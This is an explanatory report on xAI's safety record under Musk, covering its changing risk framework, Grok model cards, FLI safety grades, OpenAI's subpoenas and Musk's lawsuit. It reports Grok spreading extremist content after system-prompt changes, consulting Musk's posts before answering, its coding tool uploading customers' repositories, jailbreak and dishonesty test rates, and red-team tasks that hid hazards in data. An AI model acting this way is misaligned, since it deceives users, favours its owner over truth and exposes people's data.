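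Two days after his post, Musk returned to his own plan at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. He wanted the big American developers and "three or four" Chinese ones to test one another's models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or deliberately deceiving people. He contrasted this with "grading your own homework." International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026) presents the testing as one of several measures to pace development, while Abdullahi (2026), in *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan*, reads it as an alternative to a slowdown.

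Abdullahi's reading fits the details better. A review of a week or two would delay each release slightly without stopping training, whereas the letter Musk signed in 2023 asked for a training pause of at least six months. Competitors who tested a model could still catch real dangers, because they have the skill to find faults and a motive to report them. But they would also have a motive to exaggerate, or to go easy on a company that was about to test their own model.

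David Sacks, a former Trump official, doubted the executives' change of heart. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their new position was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect established companies. Musk, then the newcomer, had faced much the same suspicion over the pause letter.

The endorsements also led to a lawsuit. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies coordinated largely on 12 September, through Amodei's essay and the public replies from Musk, Altman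 and Hassabis, as reported in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Musk's three-word post is weak evidence against his company. US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, but publicly saying that a rival is right is not by itself an agreement, and Musk had promised nothing specific. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked for government support for a global effort to slow automated AI development.

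The plaintiffs object to the companies deciding jointly to slow down, but not to each company deciding alone, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. A joint decision is what people who fear race dynamics want. The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, and Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering safety talks. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

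## How does xAI handle the risks its owner warns about?

xAI publishes a safety framework and tests its main models, and in its own tests Grok now refuses most dangerous requests. But xAI was late with both the framework and its first model card, and in June 2026 it removed every numerical limit from the framework. Its worst public failures came from changes to Grok's instructions and from an image tool, neither of which the framework was mainly written to deal with.

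### The safety framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI met that deadline with a draft risk management framework (RMF). The *RMF Draft* (2025) promised an update within three months, but xAI (2025) published the final version on 20 August, about three months late.

xAI's draft framework applied only to future models "not currently in development". xAI later disclosed that it had begun training Grok 4 around September 2024, so the draft did not cover that model. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, xAI had published no framework that applied to it.

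| Version | Dangers covered | Numerical limits |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Malicious use and loss of control, in future models only | Limits that xAI "could" use |
| August 2025 | Malicious use and loss of control | Included a limit on dishonesty |
| December 2025 | Malicious use and loss of control | One limit on dangerous answers and one on dishonesty |
| June 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | None |

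The December 2025 version set two clear tests for releasing a model. xAI (2025) required the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which xAI had written with the biosecurity group SecureBio. The model also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, which compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

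The MASK limit was very loose, since a model could lie under pressure 49% of the time and still pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong essay about the August version, objected more fundamentally that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. A chatbot that gives a false answer when a user pressures it is very different from a system that hides its plans from its developers. The test has some use, because a model that lies easily is harder to supervise, but a pass would provide little information about the danger that worries Musk most.

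xAI also allowed itself exceptions. It wrote in December that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks found by a particular benchmark, for example if a model with dangerous hacking skills went to trusted users and helped defenders more than attackers.

The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 borrows its terms from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, xAI (2026) promises a full risk assessment of its most advanced models at least once a year. It may also run smaller evaluations, such as when it updates a model or after a serious incident, but does not commit to them. For the full assessment, staff are to list the ways a model could cause severe harm, test its abilities and tendencies, and estimate how likely and how bad each harm would be. xAI then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin of safety. If it isn't, xAI will not continue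 developing or releasing the model.

On paper, this rule is stricter than December's and drops the exception. But xAI does not define an acceptable risk. It refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" without publishing any, and names no person or committee to decide. The section on governance is two sentences long. xAI may have given regulators a fuller version, though that is a guess.

The framework is also vague about how xAI will respond to problems. Before a release, xAI may limit some features to trusted customers, add controls or repeat the assessment. After an incident, it may cut off the users involved or temporarily shut the system down. xAI promises to investigate and to send authorities any reports the law requires, but nearly every other step is optional.

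The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade. Its reviewers complained that xAI had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release. They used evidence only up to 3 June, so they were judging the earlier version of xAI's framework. xAI has since added such a procedure, but it removed the numbers that would let outsiders check whether the company follows it. The institute found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

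xAI's view of cyberattacks changed greatly between the two versions. In December it wrote that outside tests had found its models less able than a human professional at realistic attacks, so it relied on training them to refuse. Six months later, it wrote that the most advanced models could already give attackers meaningful help, and it added filters and monitoring to its list of precautions.

xAI's view of Musk's main fear, loss of control over AI, hardly changed between the two versions of its framework. Both call the exact scenarios for it "speculative", and give as an example "speculation that a superintelligent AI system hypothetically might escape the control of its developers". xAI has a point that such scenarios are hard to specify and test, but its framework gives no sign that the company's owner puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

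### Which models came with a model card

xAI now has a policy of publishing detailed model cards for each of its most advanced models, which it states on its page xAI's *Trust & Safety*. It did not start that way. Musk presented Grok 4 in a livestream on 9 July 2025, which Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) covered as a display of benchmark scores and World Series predictions. A week later Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that the company claimed to have run internal safety tests but had not published them.

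Researchers at two competitors objected publicly. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release without documentation "reckless". Their employers stood to gain if customers distrusted Grok, but the researchers' main complaint was correct and easy to check. Marks conceded that the other laboratories' practices had problems, but said that those laboratories at least tested their models before release and documented something.

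xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared on 20 August, six weeks after the model and on the same day as the final framework. It was xAI's first, so Grok 3 and its predecessors had none. The company has been more regular since. It published xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) the following April. The April card added an assessment of harmful manipulation, twelve weeks before that danger entered the framework.

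It is less clear whether the cards for the next two models came out on time. xAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and that model does have a card, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*. On 13 August, the news site Forkast complained in *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) that xAI had released a second model in a row without a card. The Grok 4.6 card is dated 12 August, so Forkast may have missed it, or xAI may have posted it a little late.

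### What the tests of Grok 4.6 found

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's most capable to date. About 20 of the card's 40 pages cover what the model can do for customers, and about 11 cover safety. The company revised the card after five days and corrected several results, including those for self-harm and dishonesty.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Direction |
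|---|---|---|---|
| Solves practical virology problems, with safeguards off | 65.5% | 67.4% | More capable |
| Refuses dangerous biology questions | 97.9% | 100% | Safer |
| Refuses dangerous chemistry questions | 96.7% | 100% | Safer |
| Complies with harmful or dual-use hacking requests | 7.8% | 6.9% | Safer |
| Gives in to standard jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safeguards) | 0.73% | 0.04% | Safer |
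| Gives in on StrongREJECT, another jailbreak test | 1.5% | 3.9% | Less safe |
| Handles self-harm conversations badly | 0.50% | 0.84% | Less safe |
| Lies under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% | Less safe |

These are mostly good results. On the hacking test, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models complied with between 23% and 36% of the requests. But xAI wrote that test itself, and a company can easily write a test that suits its own model, even without meaning to. xAI also gave an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 to unnamed outside evaluators, and wrote that they had confirmed its findings on hacking ability.

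Grok 4.6 would have met both of the limits that xAI dropped in June, so xAI probably did not drop them in order to release this model. The comparison is rough for dishonesty, because xAI now uses a version of MASK that does not count obvious role-playing as lying.

The claim that Grok 4.6 scores below the "FAIF safety thresholds" for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge is harder to accept. FAIF is xAI's abbreviation for its framework, and the June version contains no such thresholds. On the virology test, human experts tested by its makers averaged about 22%, a third of Grok's score. xAI concluded that the model would give limited practical help to "an already-trained actor". This conclusion doesn't cover people without training, although xAI warns in the framework that AI could make it easier for newcomers to develop biological and chemical weapons.

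The card has little on loss of control. It reports how often Grok lies under pressure, and that Grok almost never drops a correct answer to agree with a user. It has no results on whether the model would resist being shut down, hide its abilities or work around its supervisors, although xAI promises in the framework to test models acting on their own in closed environments.

xAI treats another old fear of Musk's as a selling point. In 2014 he warned about machines that improve themselves. The Grok 4.6 card has a section on how well the model can help to train and test new versions of itself, which xAI expects to speed up progress in other areas. In one trial, the company asked an early version of the model to make its own chat service run faster. It worked through 297 ideas in five hours and proposed seven changes, and xAI put three of them into use. They increased the speed at which Grok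 produces text by 1.5%.

That gain is small, and other companies automate their research too. But FLI's reviewers had asked xAI for this kind of measurement as a test for danger, and xAI now publishes it without saying what result would make it slow down.

### The main incidents

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X, including one about a baseball player's pay, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk, who was born there, had promoted similar claims. xAI blamed an "unauthorised modification" that had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" (quoted by Edser in *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk*). At about 3:15 a.m. California time, someone had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish the prompts, review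 changes before they took effect and monitor Grok around the clock.

Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed posts and apologised four days later. It said Grok had copied extremists because new instructions, active for 16 hours, told it to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people who were politically correct. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate.

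Both explanations are plausible, but they put much of the blame on users. xAI had also told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, which outsiders could read only because the company had promised in May to publish Grok's prompts. Within a day of the antisemitic posts, a Turkish court ordered some of Grok's posts blocked, mainly because they insulted President Erdoğan, and Poland's government said it would report xAI to the European Commission. xAI released Grok 4 the day after the antisemitic posts. Within a week, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI and three other AI companies.

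The third incident was much larger and did not come from a mistake in a prompt. At the end of December 2025, users of X found that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to put them in bikinis or remove their clothes. Users could request these edits publicly, under the person's own post. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group did not examine the prompts, so the total includes images of people who don't exist. The New York Times separately estimated that Grok produced 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

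About six weeks earlier, xAI had written that Grok 4.1's filters rejected requests involving child sexual abuse material. That statement was about the chat model, and the image tool needed its own protection.

xAI first restricted image-making in replies on X to paying subscribers, on 9 January 2026. Five days later, X announced that nobody could use Grok there to edit real people into revealing clothes. The fix was incomplete. Reuters had nine reporters try Grok afterwards with photographs of themselves and one another, and it produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests, often after they had told it that the person did not consent.

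Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and several authorities began investigations or extended existing ones:

| Date in 2026 | Authority | What it was investigating |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Whether X had protected users from illegal content |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | xAI's part in spreading sexual images made without consent |
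| 26 January | European Commission | Whether X had assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features |
| 3 February | UK Information Commissioner's Office | How X and xAI had used personal data |
| 3 February | Paris prosecutors, who searched X's offices | Sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial by Grok, added to an older case |
| 17 February | Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Whether X had broken European privacy law |

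California's attorney general also ordered xAI on 16 January to stop creating and distributing such images. On 22 January, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok "Unacceptable", citing serious safety failures, poor age checks and failing moderation. The group, which reviews media for families, tested the mobile app, the website and Grok's account on X. Apple's store rated the app suitable for 13-year-olds.

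In July 2026 a researcher found that Grok Build, xAI's coding assistant, was sending customers' entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage, possibly including passwords and access keys. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), xAI said it would delete the data.

No AI escaped human control in any of these cases, and a model that writes vile posts may still refuse to help with a bioweapon. Competitors have also had serious failures. The Future of Life Institute recounts lawsuits against OpenAI and Google by families who allege that chatbots encouraged their relatives to kill themselves.

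The incidents still matter for catastrophic risk because xAI lists system prompts among its safeguards against weapons of mass destruction. In May 2025 one person could rewrite a system prompt overnight without approval, and the checks xAI then promised did not prevent the failure in July. xAI also argues in the December framework that having Grok on X helps it spot risks and respond quickly. People did spot these problems quickly, but only after Grok had posted them to millions of users.

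Grok 4.6 produces only text, and xAI launched it first for programmers and businesses, with X and the consumer apps to follow. Its model card therefore covers neither image-making nor the public replies where Grok had failed most visibly.

### Who works on safety

xAI has had very few safety staff. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that the safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. FLI's reviewers found no evidence of a "meaningful safety team", although xAI had not answered the survey in which FLI asked companies about their teams. xAI says that it actively hires safety researchers.

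Jimmy Ba, who led research and was the most senior person responsible for safety, left xAI on 10 February 2026. He was the sixth of the twelve founders to leave, one day after Tony Wu, and he thanked Musk in his announcement. Business Insider reported in late March that the last of Musk's eleven co-founders had left. Founders leave for many reasons, including exhaustion, illness, money from the merger with SpaceX and quarrels with Musk, so the departures alone are not evidence of a dispute about safety.

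Igor Babuschkin, who left xAI in August 2025, is a partial exception. He said he would start an investment firm to support AI safety research, and that a dinner with Max Tegmark of FLI had inspired him. But he spoke warmly of the company and did not say he had left because of its safety record.

Former employees were harsher when speaking anonymously. One told The Verge in February 2026 that "safety is a dead org at xAI". Another said that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he equated safety with censorship. People who have just left a company may have grievances, and readers cannot judge the motives of unnamed sources. Still, the claim about censorship fits Musk's public statements, and the claim that safety is "dead" fits the reported size of the safety team.

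### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX published the prospectus for its share offering on 20 May 2026. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, calls the prospectus's account of the legal and regulatory risks around Grok "unvarnished". SpaceX warned in particular about Grok's "spicy" mode, which allows sexual and other provocative material. It wrote that such modes "may be more irreverent and harsher than our standard offerings".

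SpaceX told investors that a deliberate feature of Grok could harm the business, but xAI's framework from the following month does not mention it. The warning is not quite a confession, because shareholders can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, and its lawyers therefore tend to list everything they can think of. Sexualised images of strangers are also a large part of the financial risk that the prospectus covers, but only a small part of the catastrophic risk that the framework deals with.

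In the same month, Guidelight AI Standards and other organisations wrote to SpaceX investors with concerns about safety at xAI. Investors are an obvious audience because a fall in the share price would cost Musk money, but they have little power to make him act on the concerns, since he holds most of the votes.

The prospectus also shows that SpaceX earns money from Anthropic, one of xAI's critics. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the passage, in which Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Anthropic is now a customer of SpaceX as well as a competitor, which gives it a reason to prefer that its researchers criticise xAI quietly. In the same passage, SpaceX told investors that it was training Grok 5.

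### xAI's defence

Musk answers his critics by arguing that the usual safety training is itself dangerous. In December 2022 he wrote that training AI "to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly". He often cites HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew after being ordered to hide the mission's purpose from them. If developers reward a model for acceptable answers that it has reason to think false, they may teach it to deceive people. This argument is separate from his claim that a curious AI would spare humanity, and it is stronger because many safety researchers also want models to report their beliefs honestly.

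This argument works less well as a defence of Grok. xAI's critics mostly wanted published tests and a tool that would not make undressed images of strangers, and neither would have required Grok to lie. Grok has also not always sought the truth. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion, so it had looked up what its company or owner might think. xAI then changed the instructions to stop this.

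Musk has also treated demands for restrictions as attacks on free speech. When British ministers threatened action over the sexualised images, he said they wanted "any excuse for censorship". Some governments do use safety rules to silence critics, and the Turkish order in July 2025 is a reasonable example. But the January images showed people without their consent, and many countries already had laws against making or sharing such pictures.

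The company makes a more careful version of the argument when it discusses biology. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) says that a model that refuses ordinary research can hold back doctors and slow the detection of an outbreak, and calls this risk "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". xAI had outside evidence that Grok balances the two risks well. LatchBio, which tests AI on biological work, gave Grok 4.6 routine tasks and 46 dangerous ones disguised as ordinary research, with the hazard hidden in data files or false labels. Grok refused 59% of the dangerous tasks and completed 65% of the routine ones. No other model in the comparison scored above 50% on both measures.

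Grok was therefore the best of the models tested, but it failed to refuse about four in ten of the hidden hazards. Treating needless refusals and missed hazards as equally serious is hard to reconcile with Musk's warnings. A researcher who gets a needless refusal can usually ask a colleague or try another model, but nobody can take back help with an engineered disease once it has spread.

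## Did Musk's money influence the safety groups around him?

There is no good evidence that Musk's donations bought him gentle treatment from AI safety groups. FLI, whose first research grants he mostly funded, has had outside experts grade xAI four times, and the company has never scored better than a D. These grades are weaker evidence of independence than they seem, because the grading began almost ten years after his main gift, by which time FLI had a much larger donor. OpenAI suspected Musk of a different kind of influence, and in 2025 it subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised it, asking about their ties to him.

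### How FLI grades AI companies

FLI publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release and whether it protects staff who report dangers. FLI groups the indicators into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

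FLI's staff collect evidence from company documents, news reports and published test results, and send every company a questionnaire. They pass this material to a panel of outside volunteer reviewers, which had seven members in 2026. The reviewers grade companies in the domains they know best, against a fixed standard rather than against one another.

An A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth 0. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains, so the four indicators on existential safety count for as much in total as the ten on information sharing. Within a domain, reviewers decide which indicators matter most. FLI keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

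This means FLI doesn't directly control the grades, but it still chooses the reviewers, the indicators and the evidence. Two of the indicators measure cooperation with FLI: whether a company answered the questionnaire, and whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence. A company can therefore lose credit for disagreeing with FLI, whatever its safety record.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* also notes that FLI has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its worries. Mistral, a French company that came last, told Axios that the index penalises developers who publish their models' weights. Worried reviewers will probably grade every company harshly, but that does not explain why they ranked xAI below six of its competitors.

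### xAI's four grades

| Edition | xAI | xAI's place | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | D- (0.75) | 5th of 6 | C (2.13) | D+ (1.32) | D+ (1.55) | F (0.65) |
| July 2025 | D (1.23) | 4th of 7 | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C- (1.76) | D (1.06) |
| December 2025 | D (1.17) | 4th of 8 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) | D (1.10) |
| July 2026 | F (0.65) | 7th of 9 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |

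The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the first edition of the index, rated xAI highest where Musk and FLI agreed about policy. xAI scored 2.23 for transparency and communication, more than any other company. Reviewers praised it for supporting SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had lobbied against the bill, and the governor vetoed it. xAI had also answered the questionnaire, and FLI marked down companies that hadn't. Without this domain, xAI would have averaged 0.45 and come last, behind Meta at 0.80.

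The credit for SB 1047 looks fair, since the bill would have applied to xAI too. Two other details of that edition might seem to favour Musk. FLI told reviewers that it would add a small bonus to the scores of xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI because they were smaller than the leaders, but it dropped the idea and said the ranking would have been the same either way. It also described xAI as a public benefit corporation seven months after xAI gave up that status. This was probably an honest mistake, since the change was not yet widely known, and xAI got an F for governance anyway.

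Between December 2025 and July 2026, xAI's score from the Future of Life Institute fell by more than two-fifths. The images in which users undressed strangers with Grok can account for only a small part of the fall. They came too late for the December edition, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 8 November, about seven weeks before users began making them, but xAI already had an F for current harms in that edition. It lost more on governance, where it went from a D to an F, and on information sharing, where it went from a C to a D.

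xAI also left the questionnaire unanswered for the first time. That probably hurt it in both of those domains, because FLI asks 16 questions about protection for whistleblowers alone. It may also have contributed to the reviewers' harshest finding, that there was "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI or of any continuing work on existential safety. The press reports of a team of two or three people suggest that the reviewers were not far wrong.

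xAI missed a D- by only 0.05 points, so its drop from fourth place to seventh is more informative than its F. The panel had changed little, and four reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had served on every edition.

### What a failing grade can prove

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed xAI's decline among its main findings, though it could have left xAI out of the index, chosen more lenient indicators or played down the result. This is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that FLI shields Musk because of his past donations.

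It does not show how FLI would treat a donor it needed, because by the time of the first index FLI had almost nothing to lose by offending Musk. Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift to FLI was more than 47 times the most that Musk is known to have given it. Musk's last known donation came before xAI existed, and FLI now refuses money from his company.

The years just after the 2015 gift are a better test of Musk's influence. He was then paying for most of FLI's research grants and had just co-founded OpenAI, yet FLI took the modest risk of republishing Scott Alexander's essay against OpenAI's plan to share its work. One of FLI's co-founders also argued publicly for less openness than OpenAI had promised.

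FLI could also have the opposite bias and grade Musk's company harshly to counter suspicions that it favours him. The grades alone can't rule this out, but Common Sense Media, which has no comparable history with Musk, also gave Grok a failing verdict in January 2026.

### Advisory posts and campaigns

Musk could have influenced these small organisations through advisory posts as well as money. He joined CSER's advisory board in 2014, and FLI listed him among its scientific advisers. Such posts usually carry no vote, but they give the adviser a chance to be heard. They also let the organisation use a famous name, which may make it hesitate to criticise him. No public record shows Musk using either post to change what the groups researched or said.

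Max Tegmark, FLI's president, has reason to be grateful to Musk, but when he comments on the index, he criticizes the industry as a whole. In July 2025 he called it "pretty crazy" that companies opposed regulation while claiming to be a few years from superintelligence, according to FLI. A year later he said in an FLI press release, reported by Axios, that the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". He neither exempted Musk nor singled him out in these remarks.

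In *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025), Tegmark blamed a lack of regulation, which leaves even well-meaning companies with a reason to release products before their competitors do. That explanation would partly excuse every company's owner, Altman as much as Musk.

FLI's campaigns are easier to judge because they can help or hurt xAI. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have helped xAI catch up, but FLI's later campaigns would mostly restrict it. The 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which xAI is trying to build. In February 2026, FLI launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules (listed among the related items on the page for Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

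Tegmark also wants an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration for AI, so that a company would have to convince experts that its model was safe before selling it. By July 2026, Musk preferred review by competitors, with only a small role for the government. FLI has therefore moved towards stricter regulation while Musk, its former donor, has moved away from it, which is hard to explain if he had much influence over its policy.

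Where Musk and these groups agree, he probably did not have to persuade them. FLI was already worried about advanced AI when he offered it money, and he chose it for that reason. Donors can still affect a field by funding groups they already agree with, because those groups can then hire staff and run campaigns while groups with other priorities stay small. This is the most plausible way Musk's gift had influence, but the same would be true of Tallinn's or Buterin's gifts.

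### Stuart Russell's three roles

People in this field are closely connected, as Russell's roles show. He is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. In 2015 he received one of the larger FLI grants, and in 2026 he was an expert witness for Musk in the lawsuit against OpenAI. He has also reviewed companies for all four editions of the index, including the one in which xAI failed.

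The grant is weak evidence about Russell's later judgement, because it was 11 years old and a review panel, not Musk, had chosen the winners. His work as a witness is a more serious concern. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026, and on 3 June FLI sent evidence to the reviewers, including Russell, who were grading both Musk's company and the company Musk had sued.

Russell's work as an expert for Musk gave him a conflict of interest in grading xAI and OpenAI, even if he graded both fairly. The side that calls an expert usually pays for his time, and an expert who has helped make a case against a company may find it hard to judge that company afresh. FLI wrote that it chose its reviewers partly for their "absence of conflicts of interest". Its biography of Russell lists his academic posts and awards but not his work for Musk. FLI could have disclosed that work or asked him not to grade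 the two companies.

If the conflict had affected Russell's grades, it should have helped xAI and hurt OpenAI. The panel placed OpenAI second and xAI seventh, and one reviewer could not have changed that order alone. If all seven reviewers graded every domain and one of them gave xAI a C instead of an F in each, xAI's score would rise by less than 0.3, and OpenAI was 1.63 ahead. A single reviewer has more weight in a domain that few others grade, but still not enough to close that gap.

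None of this shows whether Russell himself graded xAI more kindly or more harshly than his colleagues did. His public comments apply to every developer. In December 2025 he asked companies to prove that the annual risk of losing control of AI was no more than one in a hundred million, a standard he took from nuclear reactors. He complained that they admitted the risk might be one in ten or even one in three.

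Russell's roles most likely overlap because few senior academics have worked on this danger for long. His expertise helped him win a grant and also made him useful to Musk's lawyers and to FLI. Other reviewers also had ties to people in this story. In 2024 FLI described David Krueger of the University of Montreal as a member of CSER, where Musk had been an adviser. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Encode opposed OpenAI's restructuring in a brief to the court hearing Musk's case.

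### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI suspected Encode and other groups of working with Musk. In 2025 it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of the company, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). A subpoena is a legal order to hand over evidence, and a party to a lawsuit can serve one on people outside the case. The nonprofits included Encode, FLI, The Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI).

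OpenAI also subpoenaed individuals, including Tegmark, Encode's lawyer Nathan Calvin, and Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project and was its only employee. Tegmark received his subpoena in August, and FLI received one on 2 October.

OpenAI's subpoenas covered much more than Musk. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025) reports that OpenAI asked Johnston's group, The Midas Project, for the name of every funder, with dates and amounts, and for all its documents about OpenAI's structure. The requested material included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also asked Encode for its communications about SB 53, a California AI safety law that Encode had worked on.

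Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, played down the subpoenas as routine fact-finding, according to Krietzberg (2025) in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* describes his argument that Encode had taken Musk's side early in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know about any conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Kwon said that the other groups had also seemed to oppose the restructuring, and that Musk could in theory be backing them.

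The recipients' answers gave little support to that theory. Calvin wrote that Musk was not involved with Encode, in a statement that thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #15*, a blog post hostile to OpenAI. Johnston said that The Midas Project had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year, so Musk would have to be "very thrifty" if he were funding it. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise.

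FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, called the subpoenas "quite broad" and said FLI remained focused on its mission. Of the subpoena recipients, only FLI had a well-documented financial link to Musk, and OpenAI did not need a subpoena to discover it because FLI had publicly announced his 2015 gift.

OpenAI's evidence against CANI was even weaker. The group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, which OpenAI took as a possible sign of a link to Musk. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

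No public evidence from the subpoenas shows that Musk paid any of these groups to oppose OpenAI, though the subpoenas may have produced private documents that contain more. Musk's opponents at OpenAI still believe that he works through others. On its page about him, OpenAI cites press reports of a smear campaign run by Musk and "his intermediaries". Even if he ran one, that would not show that these nonprofits took part.

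OpenAI was entitled to ask whether a litigant was funding groups that supported his side, and Johnston said he would not have minded that question. But Encode's emails about SB 53 were unlikely to answer it. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was really hard to see how the requests were relevant, and compared them to Musk's own lawsuits against nonprofits that had criticised X. A judge had allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's attempts to buy it, but said in August that the court was reconsidering after seeing how much material OpenAI was requesting.

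Some OpenAI employees objected too. Joshua Achiam, who led its mission alignment team, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that OpenAI should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He said he was speaking for himself and possibly risking his career.

The subpoenas burdened even groups that handed over little. Calvin said free legal help saved Encode, a three-person group, thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Several insurers refused to cover The Midas Project, at least one because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Musk's clearest effect on these groups therefore came from his lawsuit, which allowed OpenAI to subpoena their records.

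The dispute also offers a small test of the index's fairness. FLI and Encode had both received subpoenas by October 2025, and the panel that Revanur sat on graded OpenAI again that winter. Either group could easily have used the grading to retaliate, but OpenAI's score rose from 2.10 to 2.31.

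## What did the lawsuit against OpenAI claim, and why did it fail?

Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had turned a charity he paid for into a business that made them rich. The case failed because a jury found on 18 May 2026 that he had missed the legal deadline for both of his claims against OpenAI. The judge agreed and dismissed them the same day. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

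### From the first complaint to the trial

Musk first sued on 29 February 2024, in a state court in San Francisco, mainly for breach of contract. He withdrew that case in June, shortly before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. On 5 August he filed a broader case in the federal court for northern California, where Gonzalez Rogers presided.

In November 2024, Musk asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company while the case was pending. He had to show that he would probably win and that without the injunction he would suffer harm that money could not repair later. At a hearing in February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers said his claim of irreparable harm was a stretch. She denied the injunction in March but offered an early trial on part of the case.

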